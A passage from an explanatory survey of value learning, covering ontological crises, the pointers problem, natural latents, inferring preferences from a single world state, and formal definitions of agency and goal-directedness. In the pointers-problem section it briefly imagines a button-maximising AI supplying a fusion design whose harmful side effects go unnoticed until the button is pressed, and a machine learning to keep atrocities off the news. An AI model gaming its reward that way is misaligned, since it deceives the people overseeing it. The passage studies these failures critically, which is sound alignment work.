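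The translation can also be arbitrary. De Blanc requires that it depend only on the structure of the models, not on the states' labels. Suppose Anna has two glasses that look and behave the same, but she counts breaking her grandmother's as −20 and breaking the other as −4. If the new model also has two identical glasses, two maps fit equally well, and nothing in the dynamics shows which glass corresponds to her grandmother's. Chance can also affect the result, because the program found several solutions that no small adjustment would improve, and which one it reached depended on where it started.

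Translating values this way also makes every new utility an average of old ones, so the agent could never recognise something as better or worse than everything in its old model. For example, if the agent had valued the old cells by their distance from a fire at the left end, it should value the new end cell at 4, but the map can give that cell at most 3.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it takes too much computation for large models. He wants people to look for better methods, and suggests studying how humans reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes.

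### The pointers problem

De Blanc's agent can inspect both of its models, but when a machine acts for Anna, the old model is in her head, where the machine cannot inspect it directly. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, describes this difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*.

Suppose Anna wants her sister to be happy. Her model of the situation is a causal diagram:

```
Anna's visit → sister's happiness → sister's smile → what Anna sees
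                      ↓
                Anna's utility
```

Anna can't observe her sister's happiness directly and has to infer it, so it is a *latent variable* in her model. Wentworth points out that people mostly value latent variables. They also value what those variables are supposed to represent, rather than their own estimates of them. Anna wants her sister to be happy, not just to seem happy. But "happiness" is part of Anna's model, and a machine with a better model might describe her sister by hormone levels and the firing of neurons, with no variable for happiness. The pointers problem is to work out which variables in the world, or in another model, correspond to the latent variables in someone's model, and what it means for them to correspond.

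Wentworth assumes an ideally rational person who chooses the action a with the highest value of

E[u(X) | do(a)]

where X stands for all the variables in the person's model and do(a) means that the person sets the action to a. The difficulties that follow therefore have nothing to do with human bias.

A machine could show Anna pictures of possible worlds and ask her to rank them. She would rank a world with mass graves on the news very low, but she couldn't examine everything in each world, so the machine might learn that she wants genocides to stay out of the news. In the diagram, it would be optimising what Anna sees rather than the variable she cares about.

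Asking her to rank the machine's actions would avoid the misleading pictures, but she would have to predict everything each action would cause, and some actions might not fit into her model. Wentworth gives the example of a premodern person who has to judge genetic engineering.

Observing Anna's choices doesn't tell us what she values either. Suppose she values her sister's happiness at 1, and believes that her sister is happy 90% of the time when she smiles and 20% of the time when she doesn't. A second Anna only wants to see smiles, and values seeing one at 0.9 and not seeing one at 0.2. The two make the same choices as long as their actions can't change what a smile means. If their actions could change this, we could make the choices match again by assigning the second Anna a value for each combination of action and observation. A machine that served the second Anna could satisfy her with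 an old photograph of her sister smiling. We also can't learn from Anna's choices how much she values the happiness of people she can't affect.

If the machine adopted Anna's model, it would make her mistakes when predicting the results of its actions. But her utility function might have no input if the machine used its own model instead.

One commenter argued that an advanced AI would understand English well enough to find the variables that people's words refer to. Wentworth replied that the designers would still need a way to identify those variables inside the AI, so that they could train it to act on them. For example, suppose they train an AI to maximise how often someone presses a button, and that person promises to press it in return for the design of a fusion power generator. The AI may know exactly what the person wants and still supply a design whose side effects nobody will notice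 until after the person has pressed the button. Another commenter doubted that people's words would match the AI's variables, because people's idea of a generator includes safety features that the AI's might leave out.

### Using the person's own beliefs

Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, replied that a machine should adopt Anna's beliefs along with her utility function. She thinks the old dishwasher breaks a glass one time in ten, so she values running it at 0.5, less than the 0.7 for washing by hand. If the robot's model puts the risk at 1%, the value would rise to 0.95. But if Anna doesn't trust that model and the robot runs the dishwasher anyway, it would be risking her glasses based on an estimate she rejects.

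Demski argued that if Anna would trust it, starting from her beliefs loses nothing, because the robot would still reach the same conclusion. Suppose her estimate has the weight of ten past runs with one breakage, and the robot has records of 500 more runs with five breakages. Together they give 6 breakages in 510 runs, a rate of 1.2%. By Anna's standards, running the machine is now worth 0.94, so the robot should run it.

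One objection is that people's beliefs are often badly wrong, but Demski meant the beliefs a person would endorse on reflection, rather than those one could extract from their behaviour or brain. He would apply the same standard when something a person values turns out not to exist. If Anna wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts, the machine should learn how people would want to handle that discovery. This is a reasonable standard, but someone has to specify what counts as reflection, which takes another normative assumption. Wentworth agreed that there is no obviously correct way to handle ghosts, but he was more hopeful than Demski about finding a general method that translates most variables and reports an error for the rest.

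A reviewer of the essay asked how the machine in Demski's proposal could do better than Anna if it shares her beliefs and she already acts almost perfectly on them. The reviewer answered that the machine has different sensors and actions, including access to a computer that can test hypotheses too complex for her.

The reviewer also sketched a way to prevent ontological crises. The designers would define the utility function in one fixed model, which would have to be vague enough to fit whatever the agent later discovers. Every detailed hypothesis the agent considers would come with a map back to that model, so the function would always have an input. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has instead proposed defining value over computations.

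### When latent variables translate

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves when a translation between two models must exist. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but each explains these observations with their own latent variables. The theorem gives the conditions under which any latent variable Bob uses must determine Alice's.

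Both latent variables must satisfy *mediation*, which means that X₁ and X₂ are independent once the variable's value is known. Bob's variable is guaranteed to determine Alice's if and only if hers also satisfies *redundancy*, which means that X₁ and X₂ are each enough on their own to determine its value. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable with both properties a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately a natural latent. Any sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, distant chunks carry almost no further information about each other.

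To prove this, first suppose Alice's variable is redundant, so X₁ and X₂ each contain its value. Bob's variable accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common, so it must determine Alice's. Conversely, suppose Alice's variable is a function of whichever latent variable Bob uses. Bob could use X₁ itself, since X₂ gives him no further information about X₁ once he knows it, so Alice's variable must be a function of X₁. He could equally use X₂, so her variable must also be a function of X₂ and is therefore redundant.

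The result also holds approximately. Suppose that someone who sees either part alone is left with at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about Alice's variable, and that Bob's variable satisfies mediation to within ε_med bits. Then someone who knows Bob's variable has at most

ε_med + 2ε_red

bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

For example, let Alice's variable be whether the dishes are clean, with even odds, and let X₁ and X₂ be two blurred photographs that are each wrong 10% of the time, independently. One photograph leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. If Bob's variable satisfies mediation exactly, the bound is 0.94 bits, which is almost useless for a variable that contains only one bit. If X₁ and X₂ are two batches of eleven photographs, the majority in a batch is wrong only 0.03% of the time. Each batch then leaves less than 0.004 bits of uncertainty, so the bound falls below 0.008. Any model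 that predicts the photographs equally well and fully explains why the batches agree must then contain the state of the dishes.

This answers part of the pointers problem. If Anna's utility depends on a natural latent, a machine that meets the conditions has the information needed to compute that latent. The theorem doesn't show which function of the machine's variables computes it, and Wentworth and Lorell say that agents still have to work out which words refer to which latents. The theorem also requires the two models to agree about X₁ and X₂, though they may disagree about everything else. People want help from machines partly because machines predict better than people do, but the two models may disagree where that is true. People would therefore have to look for natural latents in areas where both already predict well.

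Natural latents don't always exist, and people value some things that are not natural latents. Wentworth's earlier essay mentions hoping that someone who went missing ten years ago is living a happy life. If that life has left no observable trace, it fails the redundancy condition.

Wentworth and Lorell's paper contains no experiment on trained models. Its one numerical test is a calculation about two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin with unknown bias. Given one batch, the uncertainty about whether heads or tails came up more often in the other is 0.058 bits on average. By the theorem, the coin's bias therefore determines this majority to within about 0.12 bits. As evidence that concepts converge in practice, the paper notes that babies learn words from a handful of examples and that different neural networks seem to develop similar internal representations. These findings fit the theory,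 but they don't show that the shared concepts satisfy mediation and redundancy. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a 2026 blog post, criticises the existing examples for relying too much on loose argument to connect the mathematics with real concepts.

Even a perfect translation may miss what someone cares about. Suppose Anna believes that a ghost visits her house on certain nights, when doors slam upstairs and candles flicker downstairs. In the machine's model, there is a draught on those nights instead. If either sign alone reveals whether it is one of those nights, and the signs are otherwise independent, then "the ghost is here" and "there is a draught" are both natural latents, and they are equivalent by the theorem. If the machine learned that Anna wants more visits, it would open a window. Whether this would satisfy her depends on what she would want if she knew about the draught, and the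 doors and candles provide no evidence about that.

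## Preferences inferred from one state of the environment

If Anna cares about something in her flat, she has probably looked after it, so the flat is evidence of what she values. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned this idea into an algorithm. A robot that has never seen Anna do anything observes the flat once, when it arrives, and infers a reward function from it.

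They hoped this would supply the preferences people forget to write down. Anna might send the robot to the door without mentioning the vase on the way, much as the engineer in Lavaland never mentioned lava. The intact vase is evidence of a preference that her instruction leaves out.

### The odds from an intact vase

Suppose the vase stands on the shortest path across the room, and walking round it takes only slightly longer. If Anna is indifferent to the vase, she takes the shortest path on half of her crossings on average, and breaks the vase the first time she does. If she cares about the vase, she always walks round it. She has crossed the room ten times, and the vase is intact.

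An indifferent Anna would leave the vase intact through ten crossings with probability (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1024, while an Anna who cares would do so with probability 1. If the robot started with even odds that she cares, the odds are now 1024 to 1. After a single crossing they would have been 2 to 1. The robot can also rule out that she wants the vase broken, since she would have broken it on her first crossing.

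| Situation | Intact if she is indifferent | Intact if she cares | Odds that she cares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 crossing | 50% | 100% | 2 to 1 |
| 10 crossings | 0.1% | 100% | 1024 to 1 |
| 10 crossings, and she slips 1% of the time even if she cares | 0.1% | 90% | 926 to 1 |
| 10 crossings, but an indifferent Anna passes the vase only once in 1,000 | 99% | 100% | 1.01 to 1 |

In the last row, the vase is in a corner where Anna hardly ever goes, so its survival is almost no evidence that she cares about it. The robot learns her preferences only about things she could easily have changed. It can't tell whether she likes the carpet, because the carpet would look the same either way.

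### Summing over the histories

In general, the robot doesn't know what happened before it arrived. Shah and colleagues assume that the person acted for T steps, starting from some state s₋T and ending in the observed state s₀. The probability of that state is

P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(s₋T) · Π π_t(a_t | s_t, θ) · P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

The sum runs over every history that ends in s₀, and the product runs over the steps of each history. As in inverse reward design, the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of broken vases, with weights θ. The policy π_t is the noisily rational policy for θ.

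With five actions and ten steps there are already about 9.8 million sequences of actions. The algorithm doesn't list them. It keeps the probability of each state at one time and uses these to calculate the probabilities for the next:

P(s_{t+1}) = Σ P(s_t) · π_t(a_t | s_t) · P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

If Anna is indifferent to the vase, the probability that it is still intact halves with each crossing, so the calculation reaches 1/1024 in ten steps. Listing the histories instead would mean checking 1,024 sequences of routes to find the only one that leaves the vase intact.

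To find the best θ, the algorithm starts from a guess and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that makes s₀ more probable. If actions have certain results, the direction for a single history is

(total features in that history) − (total features expected from someone with the current θ)

The algorithm averages this over all the histories that end in s₀, weighted by their probability, using a second step-by-step calculation like the first. Suppose its first guess is that Anna is indifferent. In the only history that fits, the vase is broken after none of the ten crossings. If Anna were indifferent, it would be broken after 9.0 of them on average. The difference is −9.0, so the algorithm lowers the weight on broken vases.

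Lowering the weight further always makes the intact vase slightly more probable, so this process would never stop by itself. Shah and colleagues add a Gaussian prior that favours weights near zero. As with unanimous preferences in a reward model, the final weight then shows that Anna minds broken vases, but it is not a reliable measure of how much she minds them.

### Tests in five small worlds

A robot that maximised only the inferred reward would mostly do nothing, because the room is already as Anna likes it. The researchers therefore added the inferred reward to a written reward that left something out, and tuned the balance between the two. They compared the resulting robot with three others. One followed the written reward alone. The other two followed it with a penalty, one for any change in the features and the other for making states harder to reach than if the robot had done nothing.

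| Test | Written reward only | Penalty for changes | Penalty for unreachable states | Inferred from the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the way to a door | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moving toy train on the way | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples to pick, but no instruction | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, and the reward mentions the train | Succeeds | If penalty is small | If penalty is small | Succeeds |
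| Train needs a battery, but the reward doesn't mention it | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase far from the person's usual route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The robot penalised for changes broke the toy train at once to keep the train's position from changing. Both penalties also discourage changes that people want. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) gives the example of a robot that buys coffee because making it would affect the water and the coffee maker. The robot that inferred preferences from the state could tell some wanted changes from unwanted ones. When it found two apples in a basket, it kept picking apples, because someone must have put the first two there.

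In the battery test, the robot found that one battery was gone and the train was running. It correctly inferred that the person wanted the train to run, but it also inferred that they disliked batteries, because the two preferences lead to nearly the same state. The second inference did no harm in the test, but it could lead a robot in a real home to throw out spare batteries.

The failure in the last row has the same cause as the problem with the corner vase in Anna's room. The person's shortest route never went near the vase, so the robot inferred almost nothing about it and walked through it. But when the robot didn't know where the person had started and treated every starting point as equally likely, some of the possible routes went past the vase, and the robot avoided breaking it.

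### The guess at how long people have acted

The robot also needs a value for T. If Anna moved in yesterday and has crossed the room once, but the robot assumes twenty crossings, it will put the odds that she cares about the vase at about a million to one instead of two to one. This particular mistake does little harm, because being careful with a vase is easy.

Mistakes about T matter more when the robot has to infer a task. Suppose someone who wants apples picks one every five steps, so the basket holds two after ten steps and should hold twenty after a hundred. A robot that finds two apples and assumes T is a hundred will conclude that the person hardly wants them. Shah and colleagues found in their tests that overestimating T still let the robot learn what to avoid but made it worse at inferring tasks, while underestimating T left it unsure about both. At worst, the robot did about as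 well as with the written reward alone. They warn that this tolerance for a wrong T may be specific to their small worlds, since real people make long plans that a robot may see only part of.

### Sampling the past instead of enumerating it

The step-by-step calculation visits every state, which is impossible in a world with continuous positions and speeds. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, sample possible histories instead. One neural network predicts the action that led to the observed state, and another predicts the state before that action. Repeating this produces a plausible past. The algorithm, Deep RLSP, then simulates forwards from the start of that past using its current guess at θ, and shifts the guess towards the features of the backward run and away from those of the forward run.

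The algorithm also learns its features by training a network to compress states. It does this on separate data, because a network that learned features from the single observed state could give that state a reward of 1 and every other state 0. The algorithm learns a backward model of the dynamics, but its forward runs still use a simulator that the researchers supply. When the researchers tried to learn a forward model too, the resulting rewards and policies worked in the model but not in the actual environment.

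The experiments tested Deep RLSP on robots in a realistic physics simulation. For each task, a robot was trained with the true reward, and Deep RLSP was given only one state from its behaviour. The experiments also tested a simpler method, which ignores the past and rewards states for resembling the observed one. The figures are average scores on the true reward.

| Task | Trained on the true reward | Deep RLSP | Resemblance to the state |
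|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah runs forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 |
| Cheetah runs backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 |
| Hopper moves forwards, with a penalty for falling | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,537 |
| Pendulum stays upright | 1,000 | 303 | 6 |

The simpler method did better in three of the four comparisons. A state here includes the speed of every joint, so one state of a running cheetah reveals most of the task. Even the pendulum result is unreliable, because it averages three runs with a standard error of 299, which suggests that only one run worked.

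The evidence for simulating the past is stronger in harder cases. Deep RLSP recovered the right behaviour in every small world where the 2019 algorithm had, while the simpler method failed in several. Deep RLSP also learned from one state to balance a simulated cheetah on its front leg, though the cheetah sometimes fell over. The researchers judged this by watching videos because their numerical measure of similarity was inconclusive. They could simulate only ten steps into the past before errors in the backward model grew too large. Training a new policy for a long time on the rewards inferred for such skills made the behaviour worse, as Goodhart's law predicts.

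Lindner and Shah (2021) also point out in *Learning what to do by simulating the past* that the "human" and the robot had the same body in these tests. The robot could therefore use the inferred policy as its own, which a household robot can't do.

### Snapshots and half-filled shelves

Both algorithms assume that the robot arrives just as the person finishes. If it arrives the day before Anna moves house, it may conclude that she likes living among packing boxes. Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, drop this assumption, along with the fixed T. They infer a person's goal g from a snapshot x taken at any point on the way:

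P(x | g) = Σ P(path | g) / (length of path)

The sum covers paths of every length that pass through x. Dividing by the length accounts for the snapshot being equally likely to catch any point on the path. Suppose the hallway is one of 4 places on Anna's only route to the kitchen and one of 20 on her only route to the shed. If a snapshot shows her in the hallway, and both goals were equally likely beforehand, the odds are 5 to 1 that she is going to the kitchen.

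Their algorithm traces paths backwards from the snapshot, a technique borrowed from software that traces light through a scene. On a 7 × 7 grid, it needed ten samples per goal to get results comparable to those of an earlier method with over 300,000. Its inferences also correlated strongly with the judgements of 200 people who saw the same snapshots. But the algorithm was meant to model how people make such inferences, and it chooses from a short list of goals, such as which of three gems someone is after. A robot would need a much richer set of goals to learn what Anna wants left alone.

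In *ConSOR* (2023), a tidying robot finds a partly filled pantry and has to put the remaining items where its owner would. Several ways of organising can fit the same shelves. The problem definition assumes that the items already there follow the owner's intended scheme, so the robot doesn't have to work out which features of the scene are deliberate and which are accidental. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025) also lets the robot use earlier observations of the user arranging objects, so its evidence includes behaviour as well as the current scene.

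### What the robot has to know already

To infer preferences from one state of the environment, a robot must know how the world changes by itself. Dust settles on a vase whatever its owner wants, so the robot should infer nothing about the owner's preferences from a dusty vase. A robot that didn't know about dust would conclude that the owner had made the vase dusty on purpose. Powerful AI systems will probably learn such facts, since they need them to make predictions. Even then, they would not use this method to infer preferences that people made no effort to satisfy. For example, people want oxygen in the air but did nothing to put it there.

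Knowing more about the world would not reveal the person's planner. Lindner and colleagues mention Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it, so we can't tell from the mess how clean he would like it to be. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also applies. If Anna wanted to smash the vase but always chose what she wanted least, the vase would be just as safe, so the odds of 1024 to 1 hold only between hypotheses that assume the same planner.

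An inferred reward also favours leaving things as they are. If Anna asks the robot to clean a messy room, the reward inferred from the mess will favour leaving it messy. In his dissertation *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, Shah calls this a "status quo bias". He proposes using the state of the world only to form the robot's initial beliefs in an assistance game, so that Anna can correct them afterwards. Shah and colleagues also suggest separating a person's task from the conditions they kept to while doing it, such as not breaking vases. People with different tasks may share these conditions, so comparing them could help to distinguish the conditions from the task.

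In the model, though, only one person has ever acted in the room. If Anna's flatmate is the one who walks round the vase, the robot will attribute the preference to Anna. The formula also requires a list of the actions open to her at each step, so someone has to tell the robot which part of the room's past was Anna's doing before it can infer anything.

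## The utility function of a pattern in a cellular automaton

In all the methods described so far, someone first specifies the person whose preferences count. Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, does without this step. He aims to state preference utilitarianism, the moral theory that one should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible, as a formula about a physical world. Economists such as Harsanyi had already written formulas that add up people's utilities, but they took the people and their utility functions as given. Oesterheld's formula has to determine which objects count and what each of them prefers.

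### Cells, structures and histories

Oesterheld models the world as a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that each have one of a few values, with a fixed rule that updates them all at every step. He generalises this slightly, since his cells need not form a grid. A *cellular system* is a triple (C, S, d):

- C is a countable set of cells.
- S is a finite set of values that a cell can have.
- d is the update rule, which turns each state of the whole world into the next one.

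A *structure* is a finite set of cells together with their values. A *history* gives the state of the world at every time step, and utility functions apply to whole histories.

If Anna lived in such a world, both she and a patch of empty wall would be structures. A patch of 10 × 10 cells has about 10³⁰ subsets, each of which is a structure, and the definition does not single out any of them.

### A goal as a reason for choosing a structure

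Oesterheld suggests that people might study a very odd organism by putting it into different environments and seeing what it does to them. If it raised the value of some utility function in many of them, that function would probably reflect something it wants. But entropy increases almost everywhere, so an organism that increases entropy doesn't necessarily want to. Very complex or specific utility functions are also implausible from the start.

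Bayes' rule can combine these considerations, but it needs a hypothesis that could be true or false. A physical world contains the structure and no separate fact about its goal. Oesterheld therefore treats two statements as equivalent:

- The utility function u is the goal of this structure.
- Maximising u was the goal of an entity that chose this structure.

The entity is imaginary, but the second statement describes a process that could have produced the structure, so it gives the structure a probability. Bayes' rule then says

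P(u | str) = P(str | u) · P(u) / P(str)

Here P(u) is the prior probability of the goal. P(str | u) is the probability that an approximately rational entity would choose the structure in order to maximise u, and P(str) is the average of P(str | u) over all goals, weighted by their priors. The assumption of rationality comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, the strategy of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Oesterheld reverses this strategy, using Bayes' rule to infer goals from behaviour.

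Suppose a region of cells can hold structure A, B or C. A goal u₁ has a prior of 0.1. The only other hypothesis, with a prior of 0.9, is indifference, which values all histories equally. An indifferent entity chooses each structure a third of the time. For structure A, the calculation is

P(u₁ | A) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 1/3 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.38 = 0.21

| Structure | Probability under u₁ | Probability under indifference | Posterior of u₁ |
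|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 33% | 0.21 |
| B | 10% | 33% | 0.03 |
| C | 10% | 33% | 0.03 |

Now suppose that all three structures serve u₁ equally well, as they might if u₁ were the goal of increasing entropy. An entity with that goal would have no reason to prefer any of them, so each would have a probability of 1/3 under u₁ too. The posterior would then be 0.1, the same as the prior, because a structure is evidence of a goal only if it serves that goal better than the alternatives do.

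The full formula also includes the time step i at which the structure exists. Without it, two identical structures at different times would have the same utility function over the whole history, so neither could care about its own happiness without caring equally about the other's.

### Adding up everyone's welfare

The welfare of a structure in a history h is the average of what the possible goals say about h, weighted by their posterior probabilities. The value of the whole history is the sum over all time steps and all structures:

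W(h) = Σ_i Σ_str Σ_u P(u | str@i) · u(h)

If u₁ assigns a history 10 and indifference assigns it 0, A contributes 2.1 and B 0.3. Oesterheld calls these figures expected utilities but says no actual utility underlies them, because only the structure exists.

Using the formula doesn't require deciding which structures are agents. Oesterheld assumes that meaningless structures, such as the patch of wall, have a high posterior only for indifference, so they don't affect which history is better. He sees this as an advantage over theories that must first define life, personhood or consciousness in physical terms.

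A high posterior for indifference may not be enough, though, because B still has a 3% probability of having the goal u₁. Seven structures that each had a 3% probability of having an opposing goal would together outweigh A, and any region that contains a person also contains an enormous number of other structures. Oesterheld acknowledges that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the comparison, and that this is hard to check because nobody can compute the formula.

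The blogger niplav (2023) points out another danger, which can arise even if a theory counts only the preferences that exist now. One of these could be a preference for as many instances of itself as possible to exist, and maximising it would fill the universe with them. Oesterheld's sum also counts every structure that comes into existence later, so each new instance would give the preference more weight.

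Someone who only wants to know Anna's utility function could avoid the sum and calculate the posterior for her alone, but they would first have to specify which cells make up Anna.

### Oesterheld's answers to the main difficulties

The posterior depends on the priors, which Oesterheld accepts are ultimately subjective. If u₁ and indifference had equal priors, the posterior for u₁ after seeing A would be 0.71 instead of 0.21. He suggests a simplicity prior for utility functions, which would count against a goal tailored to one structure. He doesn't want the prior to exclude evil or banal goals, because its purpose is to explain structures rather than judge them.

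Specifying the likelihood, P(str | u), requires a theory of what a rational entity would choose, and philosophers disagree about this. Causal decision theory evaluates an action by what it would cause, and evidential decision theory by what it would be evidence for. Oesterheld concedes that specifying the likelihood seems to require resolving this dispute.

The sums may also fail to give an answer. The sum over utility functions has uncountably many terms, but a simplicity prior gives a positive probability only to the computable functions, which are countable. The sum over time steps can still be infinite, so Oesterheld proposes subtracting one history's terms from another's and adding up the differences. If every step is worth 2 in one history and 1 in another, both totals are infinite, but the first history is better at every step. For some pairs of histories, the result depends on the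 order of the terms. Where no comparison works, he would call the histories incomparable or approximately equally good.

The sum also depends on the arbitrary scale of each utility function, as in the Pell Grant example. Oesterheld sets this problem aside, though he mentions that one could restrict utilities to a fixed range, such as 0 to 1.

The assumption of rationality is harder to remove. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that one can't tell from behaviour alone whether someone is pursuing a goal well or its opposite badly. Oesterheld's likelihood rules out the second possibility by assuming that the chooser is competent. In a sequel, *Towards a Formalization of Hedonic Well-being in Physicalist World Models* (2018), he says that for preferences this works well enough to avoid immediate refutation, but that it seems to fail for beliefs.

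The sequel defines happiness as believing that one's preferences are fulfilled. It takes a person's beliefs to be whatever one could infer from their physical state, including their memories. In one example, Bob knows accident statistics that give him a 0.01% chance of dying in a car crash next year, but he thinks the chance is 0.0001%, partly because he believes he drives better than average. The formula uses the higher figure as his belief and so underestimates his happiness. Oesterheld suggests inferring an organism's beliefs, and perhaps its preferences, from the algorithm it implements instead, but notes that interpreting a physical system as performing a computation is difficult.

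### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the intentional stance into something a computer can calculate. They compare describing a system as a *device*, which follows a rule that maps inputs to outputs, with describing it as an *agent*, which chooses its outputs to pursue a goal. A falling stone is better described as a device, because wanting to reach the ground wouldn't explain why its path is a parabola. The part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves reacts to the board without searching ahead, but it is better described as an agent, because "it wants to win" is much shorter than a list of its weights. A thermostat is about equally easy to describe either way.

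If both kinds of explanation start with a probability of one half, then

P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

where each M is the probability of the observed behaviour, averaged over all explanations of that kind.

In their experiments, a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent heads for one balloon by the shortest route but makes some mistakes. A device's move depends on what is in front of it and the direction it last moved, which gives 24 situations and over 10¹⁴ possible rules. The odds in the table follow from the probabilities the researchers report.

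| What the triangle does | Better explanation | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | Nearly 300 million to 1 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | Device | More than 10 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Heads for one balloon, then changes to another | Agent | About 7 × 10¹⁴ to 1 |
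| Makes 100 random moves | Device | 12 to 1 |

The slow route to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of a goal than the direct route to the magenta one, because the blue balloon is harder to reach. The triangle that changed balloons counts as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals. Without that option, the odds would have favoured the device explanation by about 10¹² to 1. The result therefore depends heavily on which explanations they include, as they accept when they call the probability subjective.

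A general simplicity prior would bring back a problem, because a device's rule can be any program, including one that takes a description of an agent and works out what the agent would do. Describing an agent as a device therefore adds only the length of that program to the description, so the evidence for agency can never exceed a fixed limit. Orseau and colleagues suggest a prior that also penalises long computations, which greatly weakens this limit. Their method still requires someone to identify the system and its inputs and outputs first, so it can't pick out the triangle from the rest of the grid.

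### Systems that would have acted differently

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that Orseau and colleagues' definition considers only what a system actually does, so it may wrongly classify a rock as an agent if the rock is exactly the right size to block a pipe. Oesterheld's formula seems open to the same objection, since an entity that wanted to stop the water would choose exactly that rock. Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. This excludes the rock, which would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

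In their example, a mouse stands between two squares and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up where it intended 75% of the time and on the other side 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the right only 10% of the time, these figures swap. A mouse that has had time to learn about the change will start going left. It will also go left if the experimenter changes the ice so that it slips 75% of the time.

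The experimenter can then test whether the mouse cares about where it ends up or only about the cheese, by making the chance of getting cheese independent of the mouse's position. If the mouse stops adapting to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. The experimenter could not distinguish these two possibilities by observing the mouse without intervening.

Kenton and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, their algorithm correctly identifies which variables are decisions, which are utilities, and which belong to the same agent. One is that every agent responds optimally to every intervention, so they too assume rationality from the start. Another is that the experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way, which is feasible in a simulation but not with people. The experimenter also needs a list of variables, such as the mouse's move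 and the position of the cheese, which a cellular automaton doesn't provide.

By this definition, a thermostat is not an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. The same applies to a trained reinforcement learning policy that no longer changes. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. This is close to Oesterheld's idea that a structure's goal is the goal of whoever chose it, except that the thermostat's designers are real.

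### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how well a utility function predicts what a system does. They note that Oesterheld did not consider specific models of behaviour, which his likelihood needs. They use noisy rationality. For a single decision with k possible actions, their score is

MEG = max_β E[log π_β(a | s) − log(1/k)]

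where π_β is the noisily rational policy for the utility function and the average is over what the system really does. The score is the improvement over guessing at random.

Suppose a mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and the utility is 1 for cheese and −1 for no cheese. The best β is ln 2, which predicts exactly 80%. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing would give ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0. Doubling the utilities doesn't change the score, because the best β halves.

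A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because MacDermott and colleagues allow β to be negative. They suggest that one could instead give such a mouse a negative score, which would count it as avoiding cheese on purpose rather than wanting cheese and being bad at getting it.

They tested the score in a small grid where an agent tries to reach a corner while wind pushes it towards a cliff. The score fell as the agent's moves became more random. It also fell when they enlarged the target from one square to four, even though the agent still behaved optimally. An easier target makes success weaker evidence of a goal, as with goals that every structure serves equally well.

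The score stayed high when the researchers searched for the utility function that best predicted the behaviour. The agent always went to the nearest target squares, so a function that rewarded only those squares predicted its moves better than its real utility function did. The search therefore gave good evidence that the agent was pursuing a goal, but the function it found was too narrow.

The score also depends on which variables the utility function can use. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of taking exactly the actions it takes. This is the same reward as in the greedy pair. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining utility over states of the world instead of actions. If they leave out the variable that the system is optimising, the score may be misleadingly low, so they treat the score as a measure of the available evidence. Calculating it requires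 running different policies in the environment, which may be intractable in large environments.

### Disagreement about whether goals are there to be found

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one of its examples, a black hole replaces a mouse's cheese, and the mouse falls into it whichever way it goes. Random behaviour is then as good as any other, so one can't tell whether the mouse is pursuing the black hole. This is a weak objection to MacDermott and colleagues' score. That score is zero when every policy gives the same utility, which is correct if zero means that there is no evidence.

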